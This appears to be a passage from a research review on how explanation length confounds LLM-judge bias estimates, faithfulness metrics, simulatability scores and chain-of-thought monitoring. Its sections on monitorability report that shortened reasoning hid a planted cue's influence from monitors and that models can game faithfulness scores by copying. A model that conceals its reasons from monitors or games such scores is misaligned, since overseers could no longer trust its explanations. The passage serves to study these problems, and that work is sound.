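An evaluator could drop the assumption of one quality level per model and give every response its own. But then the calculation has no unique answer, as Xu and colleagues proved. They studied judges that compare items in pairs, using the model

log-odds of choosing A over B = θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ

where θ is an item's quality, x is its length or some other visible feature, c is the judge's bias toward that feature, and κ is its preference for the item shown first. Now add δx to the quality of every item and subtract δ from c, for any number δ. The difference in quality grows by δ(x_A − x_B), and the bias term shrinks by the same amount. Every prediction stays the same.

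Suppose explanation A is elaborate (x = 1) and explanation B is terse (x = 0). After averaging over both orders of presentation, the judge chooses A 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. At least three accounts fit this equally well:

| θ_A | θ_B | c | Predicted log-odds | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The explanations are equally good, and the judge favors elaboration |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A is better, and the judge is unbiased |
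| −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | A is worse, and the judge strongly favors elaboration |

Adding a third explanation would not help, because its quality would also be unknown. However many comparisons the judge makes, an evaluator can learn only the sum θ + cx for each item, up to a constant. The evaluator can, however, estimate the position preference κ by showing the judge the same pair in both orders.

Xu and colleagues checked the result on 48 sets of items judged by four open-weight models. For each set, they tried a range of values for c and re-estimated the items' quality each time to best fit the verdicts. They measured the fit in nats, where a loss of one nat makes the verdicts about 2.7 times less probable. The fit changed by 0.0000 nats in all 48 sets, including the largest, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

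Software will still give an estimate of c, because these models usually include a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before seeing the data. The usual prior treats quality as unrelated to length. With the researchers' default settings and enough comparisons to establish the 73% figure, the calculation would attribute 0.83 of A's advantage to bias and 0.17 to quality. This split comes from the prior, so a different prior would change it.

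Residualising, a simpler method, relies on the same assumption. The evaluator fits a line that predicts scores from length, then subtracts the predicted score from each actual score. For the five judges with a clear bias, residualising and the full model both recovered about 85% of the best items, compared with 61% without correction. Residualising did this well because Xu and colleagues had assigned elaboration independently of quality in that benchmark.

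### When correction makes a ranking worse

In real data, length and quality often go together. On SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the method found 52% of the best summaries without a length correction and 43% with one. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, the correction lowered the share from 58% to 52%.

In simulations by Xu and colleagues, correcting for length helped less as the correlation between quality and length rose, and it became harmful at a correlation of between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the settings. This limit was lowest for mildly biased judges, where there was little bias to remove, and for small sets of items. The researchers warn against using any of these values as a threshold for a new task.

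Correcting for length also makes results worse when the judge has no length bias. In a simulation of this case, the share of the best items recovered fell from 86% to 79% after correction.

Explanations may well exceed these limits. An explanation that names more of the influential factors usually needs more words, so quality and length are probably positively correlated to some degree. An evaluator who corrects for length without checking this correlation is assuming that it is small.

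### Trusted labels

Trusted labels supply the missing information. Xu and colleagues used human labels on LLMBar to fit a correction for length and formatting. The correction raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the labels from 58% to 86% on one adversarial set and from 63% to 80% on another. Agreement hardly changed on the ordinary pairs (94% before and 93% after), where length was a legitimate sign of quality.

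They also propose applying the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. They tested this rule 6,000 times for each number of labels, on 60 sets of items. With five labels, the rule wrongly applied the correction twice. With ten or more, it never did, though the true error rate could still be as high as 6% of sets at 95% confidence.

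The rule is cautious, so it often leaves the correction off when it would help. Where correction was appropriate, the rule applied it 22% of the time with five labels and 59% with 40. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as having the cheap judge evaluate one set, but an evaluator can reuse the decision for similar sets.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, defines length bias as how often the judge prefers the longer response minus how often human labelers do. This avoids penalizing a judge for preferring longer responses that people also find better, but it builds any length bias the labelers have into the baseline.

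Faithfulness evaluators have a better standard than human preference because they can measure each factor's influence directly. They can compute hit rates and false-alarm rates without assuming how quality relates to length.

### The same explanation at two lengths

The other option is to show the judge the same content at two lengths. The two versions have the same quality, so θ cancels and the log-odds of choosing the longer version are c + κ. Averaging over both orders removes κ.

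Suppose an evaluator elaborates explanation B without adding any content, and the judge prefers the elaborated version 60% of the time. Then c, the log-odds of that preference, is 0.4. If the judge's bias is the same for A, 0.4 of A's advantage over B comes from bias and the remaining 0.6 from quality.

Xu and colleagues tested this design on the same four judges. Changing c altered the fit by 10.8 nats with eight pieces of content, each in a terse and an elaborate version, and by 172.7 nats with 40 pieces. Ordinary comparisons had provided no information about c at any sample size.

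For hint tests, an evaluator could lengthen explanations that don't admit to using a hint, without adding an admission, and see whether the judge reports more admissions. Lengthening explanations that do admit to using a hint would show whether the judge overlooks admissions in longer text. The added text should resemble the elaboration that verbose models write, not obvious padding.

Paired versions measure the judge's bias, but they can't show whether a model's extra mentions were informative. Rewriting one of Model V's explanations at half the length, with every mention kept, would show how the judge reacts to the extra words. But both versions would mention the same factors, so determining whether V was right to mention them still requires measuring each factor's influence.

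### A ranking that reversed

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) reports a case in which adjusting for length reversed a conclusion. The paper studies systems that answer questions from documents they look up. A model answered 50 questions under three prompts. One asked for a single short sentence, another for an answer based on the context, and the third for a detailed answer with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 then split each answer into claims and judged whether the documents supported them.

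The researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the share of claims that the source documents support, which is different from whether an explanation reports what produced an answer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), which examined the use of such scores as a training reward, found that models can game them too, by copying sentences from the documents.

To adjust for length, Levy and colleagues residualised the scores on the logarithm of each answer's length and added back the overall average.

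| Prompt | Average length in tokens | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Neutral | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Verbose | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

Concise answers scored 0.18 higher than verbose ones before the adjustment and 0.11 lower after it. The neutral prompt had the highest raw score, and the verbose prompt had the highest adjusted score.

Levy and colleagues conclude that concise answers have a raw advantage because they contain fewer claims to verify, and that verbose answers are better supported relative to the number of claims they make. That doesn't follow, because the score is already the share of claims that are supported. If each claim has an 80% chance of being supported, an answer with one claim and an answer with ten have the same expected score. The raw figures are more useful to a reader who wants to know how far to trust the claims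 in an answer.

The adjusted figures show only that the verbose answers did better than a line fitted to all 150 answers would predict for their length. If that line had been less than about 62% as steep, concise answers would still have been ahead of verbose ones after adjustment. The correlation between length and score was −0.46 among the verbose answers, but only about −0.06 among the concise answers and among the neutral ones. The adjustment therefore lowered the concise answers' scores to remove a benefit of brevity that was hardly visible within that group.

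With other prompts, even the raw gap was reversed. On a larger collection of documents, a prompt that asked the model to cite a passage for each claim scored 0.774, while a one-sentence prompt scored 0.613 on the same questions. The longer prompt also told the model to say when the documents were insufficient, so length was not the only difference. These results give little reason to expect a fixed relationship between length and support that an evaluator could estimate once and correct for everywhere.

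### When disclosure takes words

Dubois and colleagues describe length as an "undesirable mediator", a variable through which a model affects the verdict and whose influence they want to exclude. Excluding it is reasonable for a chatbot leaderboard, where a model could score higher by saying the same thing in more words. It is harder to justify for explanations, because disclosing another reason takes more words. Holding length constant then removes part of what the evaluator wants to measure, a problem statisticians call over-adjustment.

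In an extreme case, adjusting for length removes the whole difference between two models. Suppose every explanation is 40 words long, or 60 if it admits that a hint influenced the answer. Model D admits this 80% of the time and Model E 20%. If an evaluator scores admissions as 1 and omissions as 0, then regresses the scores on length and keeps the residuals, the regression line will fit every point exactly and both models will have the same adjusted score.

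Real explanations also vary in length for reasons unrelated to disclosure, which makes the problem smaller. If that variation had a standard deviation of 10 words, the fitted slope would be half as steep, and the gap between D and E would shrink from 60 points to 30. With a standard deviation of 20 words, the gap would shrink only to 48. The adjustment removes more of the difference when length reflects disclosure more closely.

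*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about refusals. It compares two ways of getting models to follow written principles, and one produced final responses about twice as long as the other's. Part of the extra length came from refusals that included reasons and alternatives, which are hard to give briefly. Penalizing that extra length would have penalized behavior the researchers wanted.

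Researchers can avoid adjusting for length later by limiting it before the model writes. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) tested whether mentioning sustainability in a recommendation changed the choices of 529 people choosing between coffees or hotels. Every explanation had two sentences and at most 50 words, so that differences in length would not confound the results.

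A limit like this has its own drawback, because adding one reason leaves less room for others. In that experiment, the explanations that left out sustainability used both sentences to discuss how the item suited the user, while the others gave one sentence to sustainability. That trade-off may be useful in a test of faithfulness, since the limit restricts how many factors an explanation can include. But the result would describe the model under a word limit, and its explanations might include more factors in ordinary use. F-AUROC doesn't depend on a single limit, because it compares hits and false alarms at several lengths.

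### Difficulty and error

Length also correlates with question difficulty and with mistakes. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) examined 1,303 chains of thought that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Human labels don't reliably show what produced an answer, but they let the researchers compare many detection methods on the same data.

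People labelled 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers. A rule that labelled every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful would catch 69% of the unfaithful chains and wrongly flag 29% of the faithful ones. On the subset with complete data, this rule had an area under the ROC curve of 0.696, which matched or beat every specialized metric in the study. Only the GPT-4o-mini judge scored higher, at 0.771 on the same subset.

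The rule requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used as a detector. But it shows that a faithfulness metric can look successful by detecting wrong answers. When Angdembay and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, none of the specialized metrics was reliably better than chance. They also cite a 2024 study by Bentham and colleagues, which found that models' faithfulness scores largely tracked their accuracy.

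Adjusting for length was useful here for checking whether length explained a metric's results. One metric counted reasoning steps that did not follow from the question or earlier steps. Among correct answers, it seemed to detect unfaithful reasoning, with an area under the curve of 0.622. But when the researchers divided the count by the total number of steps, the metric's performance fell to chance, and the number of steps alone produced the same pattern. Two other metrics remained predictive after adjusting for length, so length did not explain their results.

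The same adjustment can mislead when question difficulty, not length, causes unfaithfulness. Suppose a model writes 100 words on easy questions, where 14% of its explanations are unfaithful, and 400 words on hard ones, where 45% are. Length has no effect within either group. A line fitted to these averages would still predict about 10 percentage points more unfaithfulness for every extra 100 words. If a second model had the same rates of unfaithfulness but wrote 200 more words on every question, an evaluator using that line would conclude that it was about 21 points better than expected, solely because it was more verbose.

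More accurate models sometimes write longer answers. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of about 0.7 between a model's average answer length and its accuracy. It attributes this to capability, since GPT-5.5 had the second-best accuracy with one of the shortest averages, about 990 words. Experts' reference answers averaged 536 words. Subtracting a length effect estimated across those models would mostly penalize the capable ones.

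Comparing explanations of the same question removes much of this confusion. Evaluators can also report results separately for right and wrong answers, as Angdembay and colleagues did. Neither method requires estimating the effect of length.

### Matching on length

Evaluators can compare models at similar lengths instead of estimating an effect of length. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes this approach to monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect certain behaviors from a model's reasoning. The company observes that longer outputs are often easier to monitor. It ran its own Beam model and GLM-5.3-Flash at three levels of reasoning effort each and compared their scores where the output lengths were similar.

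In one test, the prompt claimed that an authority figure supported a planted answer. Beam scored about 0.90 and GLM-5.3-Flash between 0.5 and 0.6. In another, the prompt contained a leaked answer, and Beam also scored higher at comparable lengths, though the margins of error were wide. The score was g-mean², which penalizes false alarms but still favors Model V over Model C in the earlier example. Controlling for length therefore addresses a weakness in the score.

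Matching also avoids treating a model's default length as a fixed trait. During training, Reflection AI subtracted a length penalty from Beam's reward to offset the reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher. A larger penalty would presumably have made Beam's responses shorter.

Reflection AI changed each model's settings so that both models could answer the full set of questions at each length. An evaluator can instead generate explanations normally and keep only pairs of similar length, but the explanations kept may be unusual. If one model usually writes 100 words and another 300, the pairs with about 200 words each will combine the first model's longest explanations with the second model's shortest. The first model may have written its long explanations for hard questions, and the second its short explanations for easy questions.

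*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) found that two judges with different tastes still disagreed when the outputs they compared differed in length by at most 10%. One judge preferred one model in 54 of 55 matched comparisons, while the other preferred that model in 5 of 49. The paper cautions that matching selects a subset of outputs and does not show what would happen if the effect of length were removed.

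*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* used a gradual version of the same check. It first compared only the pairs in which the usually longer method had written the shorter response, then relaxed this limit until it included every pair in which both methods had revised their answer. The win rates stayed largely the same, which is good evidence that length alone did not produce the overall result, although the pairs in the strictest comparison may be unusual.

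Two explanations of equal length can mention different numbers of factors, since one might list many in a few words and the other might discuss one in detail. For faithfulness tests, matching the number of mentions would be better than matching length. If two models make the same number of mentions on tests with the same numbers of influential and non-influential factors, the one with more hits must also have fewer false alarms. An evaluator could match the number of mentions by asking each model to name exactly three factors.

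## Do longer explanations reveal more about what the model will do?

A longer explanation reveals more if its extra words contain a reason that a shorter one would have left out. In most of the studies so far, extra length alone did little to help observers predict a model's behaviour. In these studies, an observer predicts a model's answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Simulatability is how much the explanation improves the observer's predictions.

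Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant who has a low income and a past bankruptcy. If it explains that the income was too low, an observer can predict that it would approve an otherwise identical applicant who earned more. An explanation that listed every detail in the application without saying which one mattered would be longer, but it wouldn't help the observer make that prediction.

### Normalized simulatability gain

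Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure simulatability with a score called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

Accuracy is the share of related questions for which the observer correctly predicts the model's answer. The observers, or predictors, are other language models. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they did not help, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

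For Gemini 3 Flash, the predictors were right 74.63% of the time without explanations and 82.44% with them, a gain of 7.81 points out of a possible 25.37, so the NSG is 30.8%. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose from 71.62% to 79.68%. This gain was slightly larger, at 8.06 points, but the possible gain was also larger, at 28.38 points, so the NSG is lower, at 28.4%.

Copying the question into the explanation does not raise a model's NSG, because the predictor has already read the question. Suppose an observer reads a model's explanation of its answer to a question that contains an inserted word, then predicts whether removing the word would change the answer. Half of the 200 words are influential, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If the observer predicts a change whenever the explanation mentions the word, its accuracy is 71.5% for both Model V and Model C. Both models therefore have an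 NSG of (71.5 − 50) ÷ 50, or 43%. In this balanced test, NSG equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a model that copied out every question would score 0.

But NSG does not penalize length. Model V's explanations mention about 2.5 times as many of the inserted words as Model C's, yet the two models tie on NSG. A 1,000-word explanation would score as well as a 50-word one that produced the same gain. Extra text lowers the score only if it confuses the predictor, and a language model will process far more of it than most people would read.

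Evaluators also need related questions that change the model's answer fairly often. If only 1.4% of the inserted words were influential, an observer could be right 98.6% of the time by never predicting a change. Neither model's mention of a word would be strong enough evidence to change that prediction, so both models would have an NSG of 0.

### Leaking the answer

The comparison with a no-explanation baseline comes from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The observer in that paper predicted the model's answer to the same question that the explanation was about, so an explanation ending "so the answer is exhaustion" would let the observer predict the answer without learning anything about the reasons for it.

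Hase and colleagues trained T5-Base, a small language model, to act as the observer. They tested it with the question alone, the explanation alone and both together. If it could get the answer from the explanation alone, they classified the explanation as leaking. They then measured the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two:

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

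Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average gain is 26 points, but the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score, which weights the two groups equally, is 10.

The adjustment made a large difference on a set of commonsense questions. Given one model's explanations, the observer predicted 92.3% of the model's answers, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 points, while the human explanations had an LAS of 14.7. Crowdworkers' ratings would not have revealed this difference, because they correlated poorly with LAS and most closely with whether an explanation leaked the answer. Leaking is not a fault in itself, since about 85% of the human explanations also leaked the answer by the observer's estimate.

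NSG avoids this kind of leakage because the predictor already knows the original answer and has to predict the answer to a related question. An explanation can still happen to contain that second answer, and a longer explanation is more likely to.

### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign, were based on real records. The second question in each pair usually used another real record that differed in at most two features. One of the seven datasets contained moral dilemmas for a self-driving car.

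Explanations improved predictions for every model, with NSG ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The smallest models had the lowest NSG, but size made no consistent difference among the proprietary models.

The averages include some bad failures. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

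Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is somewhat harsh, because the definition does not require any predictor to have been right before reading the explanation.

Some errors are also unavoidable because models do not always answer the same question the same way. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

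The gains may come partly from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes. When a model's answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% with them. If answers stayed the same in about 63% of pairs, this improvement would account for that predictor's entire gain of 10.9 points. Any text that argued for the original answer might reduce these errors in a similar way, whether or not it gave the model's real reasons.

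People may benefit less than these predictors do. The small accuracy gain in the GPT-4 user study from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* amounts to an NSG of only about 5%.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

To test whether any sensible explanation would suffice, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They also excluded predictors from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation.

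| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another family's | Lead, in points | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

Models' own explanations helped more in every family, but about nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model's explanation was swapped in. Much of what helps the predictor is therefore not specific to the model that wrote the explanation. It may not all be generic, though. Two models that diagnose diabetes from the same record may both rely on the patient's glucose level, in which case either model's explanation would correctly describe both.

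The swap matched explanations by the answer they supported, not by length. However, a difference in length could not produce this pattern by itself. If some families' explanations were more useful only because they were longer, those families would do better with their own explanations and the rest would do worse. The leads would then average about zero, but all five were positive.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the lead to privileged self-knowledge, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign of such knowledge in *Would this change your answer?* They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Qwen learned to predict Llama's behaviour as well as Llama learned to predict its own, and vice versa.

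The two results are compatible. In Karvonen's experiment, the outside model trained on the same evidence about the target model as the target did, while in the swap, the outside model had only explained its own answer. A model's explanation could therefore contain useful information about that model's habits, even if another model could have learned the same information by observing it.

### Longer reasoning by the same model

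Mayne and colleagues compared the length of a model's reasoning with whether its explanation helped gpt-oss-20b make a correct prediction. Across eight proprietary models, the correlations were all slightly negative, from −0.018 to −0.061. Even the strongest would account for less than 0.4% of the variation.

They caution that harder questions may both require longer reasoning and be harder for predictors. This could hide a benefit of longer reasoning. Suppose that on easy questions, explanations improve predictors' accuracy by 10 points after 200 tokens of reasoning and by 14 points after 400. On hard questions, they improve it by 2 points after 800 tokens and by 6 points after 1,000. Longer reasoning adds 4 points at each level of difficulty, but the overall correlation between length and improvement is negative. They also measured the length of the reasoning trace, not of the explanation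 that the predictor read.

Varying a model's reasoning effort on the same questions reduces confounding by question difficulty. Higher effort slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's NSG and made no clear difference for GPT-5.2.

For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also gave predictors either the explanation written for the user or the full chain of thought. The explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722, yet the explanations had the higher NSG. The two texts differed in more than length, since the prompt for the explanation asked for the important features. Still, the result shows that a text five times as long can be less useful for predicting what a model will do.

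### Training models to reason briefly

Lewis-Lim and colleagues changed the length of reasoning through training. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on maths problems with three methods:

- ThinkPrune cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed limit, so responses that are already short face no further pressure.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalizes the model for missing it in either direction.
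- A group length penalty rewards correct responses for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for 15 settings in all, and measured how much each chain of thought helped predictors on the datasets Mayne and colleagues used. NSG was significantly lower than before training in 11 of the 15 settings.

In the other four, shorter reasoning was at least about as informative. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's chains of thought by 42% and Olmo's by 29% without reducing NSG. The group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's chains of thought by 65%, and the model's NSG rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

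Most of the losses came with less consistent answers. Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and 0.46 with the change in length. For example, before training, Olmo nearly always followed the patient's glucose level when predicting diabetes and named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it still named glucose but no longer followed it reliably. Its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its NSG on that dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

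The two correlations do not give a fair comparison of consistency and length. Inconsistent answers lower the maximum possible NSG, so some correlation between consistency and NSG is built into the measure. Shortening the reasoning may also have made the answers inconsistent. With only 15 settings, a correlation of 0.46 could be due to chance.

Comparing the NSG with its maximum gives a better idea of how much information the text lost. Before training, Qwen3-4B had an NSG of 32.7% out of a possible 64.0%, or 51% of the maximum. The group penalty shortened its reasoning by 75% and lowered the maximum to 49.2%. The NSG would have been about 25% if the chains of thought had remained equally informative, and it was 23.0%, so the lower maximum explains most of the drop. The same was true in eight of the 11 settings with losses. The three exceptions were all versions of Qwen3-4B, and in two of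 them the lower maximum explained only about a quarter of the loss. For that model, shorter reasoning may well have left out useful information.

The L1 results allow a more direct test of length, because the trained model is the same and only the target in the prompt changes:

| Model | NSG before training | 512-token target | 1,000-token target | 3,000-token target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 30.6% | 26.4% | 25.3% |
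| Qwen3-4B | 32.7% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 20.3% |

Asking for more reasoning did not consistently help. Qwen3-8B's NSG was about five points higher with the shortest target length than with the longest. For Olmo, training lowered NSG by about 17 points at every target length, so something other than the requested length must have caused most of the drop.

Even the original chains of thought were poor at showing what would change an answer. When the model answered the related question differently from the original, reading the chain of thought made predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate, so the overall gain must have come from questions where the answer stayed the same. In one example, two patients differed only in genetic risk, and Olmo diagnosed only the one with the higher risk. Its reasoning about the other patient discussed genetic risk at some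 length but ended up relying on glucose. All three predictors were right without that reasoning and wrong with it. A test that counted mentions would have given Olmo credit for discussing genetic risk.

### Detecting outside influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could still tell when something in the prompt had swayed the answer. In one test, the prompt revealed the user's opinions. In the other, a medical question came with a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". They scored the monitor with g-mean², which combines hits with a weak penalty for false alarms.

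Sycophancy remained easy to detect. No trained model's score fell by more than 0.08, although chains of thought were up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest tended to begin by summarizing the user's views and relating the answer to them.

The medical cues were harder to detect after heavy compression. Most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2 with the 512-token target. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop was smaller with the longer targets, which is good evidence that length mattered here, since the trained model was the same.

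The shorter reasoning left out the words that presented the cue as a reason for the answer, which hid the cue's influence in two ways. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often presented the cue as agreeing with its own clinical argument, in 37% of cases compared with 11%. For example, it wrote that "colleagues correctly identify" the condition.

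Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that detection depends on how much training shortens a model's usual reasoning, not on the final length. They note that Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but Olmo scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. However, the two models may need different amounts of text to reason about the same question. Within one model, relative and absolute length rise and fall together, so these results cannot separate their effects.

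### Which extra words help?

The best evidence that longer explanations reveal more about what a model will do comes from Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). They asked three open models questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy by 18.4 to 24.0 points, while concise explanations written after the answer raised it by 2.8 to 4.5.

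Part of that advantage may be leakage. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model had already noted in its reasoning that the passage never mentioned such an office, so the predictor could easily guess that the model would decline to answer. Reasoning that covers more of a passage is more likely to touch on the subject of the next question. Consistent with this, Llama 3's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other models' answers.

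Hong and Roth also built explanations by naming the parts of the passage that most influenced the answer. Naming the top sentence raised the predictor's accuracy by an average of 13.8 points, and naming the top three raised it by 16.9, only about 3 points more. Naming even three individual words hardly helped. When GPT-4o-mini turned the top-ranked evidence into more fluent prose, the gain was only 1.7 to 2.4 points. The predictor had the whole passage in every case, so the useful information was which sentence mattered.

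Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, isolated length more carefully, but they measured whether answers were correct, not whether reasoning was faithful. They sampled each of 25 models repeatedly on the same question and paired responses that followed the same plan but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. For 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer responses were no more accurate on a set of maths problems (a difference of −0.5 percentage points).

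Before this matching, the correlation between length and accuracy in Qwen3-4B's responses was −0.25. It disappeared once the plan was held fixed, because longer responses had tended to come from harder attempts. Where longer responses did help, as with some DeepSeek models, the extra text more often checked the work. Extra text that restated or elaborated made no difference. Faithfulness researchers could use this design by pairing long and short explanations that give the same reasons, then comparing how well each helps a predictor anticipate what the model will do.

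Explanations can also be useful without being faithful. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put worked examples with explanations into prompts and measured how well models then answered new questions. Explanations written by another model often helped more than the model's own. Swapping explanations between examples usually lowered accuracy, so the content had to fit the example, but it did not have to describe how the model reached an answer.

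Dhaini and colleagues also found that two faithfulness metrics gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations. That figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because one metric labelled only the top quarter of explanations faithful. If the other labelled three-quarters faithful, half the labels would conflict even if both metrics ranked the explanations identically.

The evidence suggests that an explanation's content matters more than its length. Very short reasoning can leave out the sentence that identifies a cue as the reason, and step-by-step reasoning can contain details that a brief summary omits. But once a model has stated its main reason, a longer explanation seems to add little. Sometimes one sentence is enough, as when Karvonen and colleagues investigated why Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function and concluded that the parameter names "max"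 and "min" had misled it. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, as that short explanation predicts.

### Changing only the length

Comparing a verbose model with a terse one cannot show what the extra words contribute, because the models may also differ in how consistent they are, how easily a predictor can guess their answers without an explanation, and which reasons they give. Even a perfect correlation between length and NSG across models could be due to these other differences.

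Experiments that vary the length of one model's explanations avoid many of these differences, but training and prompting test different things. Training a model to be brief shows how that pressure affects the model, including its answers. Requesting a different length in the prompt shows what a user would get by asking for more detail, although it can also change the model's answers if it reasons before answering.

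Rewriting an explanation after the model has answered isolates the effect of the text. An evaluator could take a 60-word explanation and make two 120-word versions, one elaborating on the same reasons and one adding another factor known to have influenced the answer. The model's answers stay fixed, so their consistency cannot affect the comparison. If NSG were 30% for the original, 30% for the elaborated version and 36% for the version with the added factor, the improvement would come from the added factor. This would not show whether the model would have disclosed that factor if asked for a longer explanation, which can only be tested by changing the prompt.

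The choice of predictor could change the result. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and found that the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An evaluator who used only a weak predictor might have concluded that the added detail was informative. Evaluators who use only language models as predictors also assume that people can find the useful reason in a longer text, which testing people would check.
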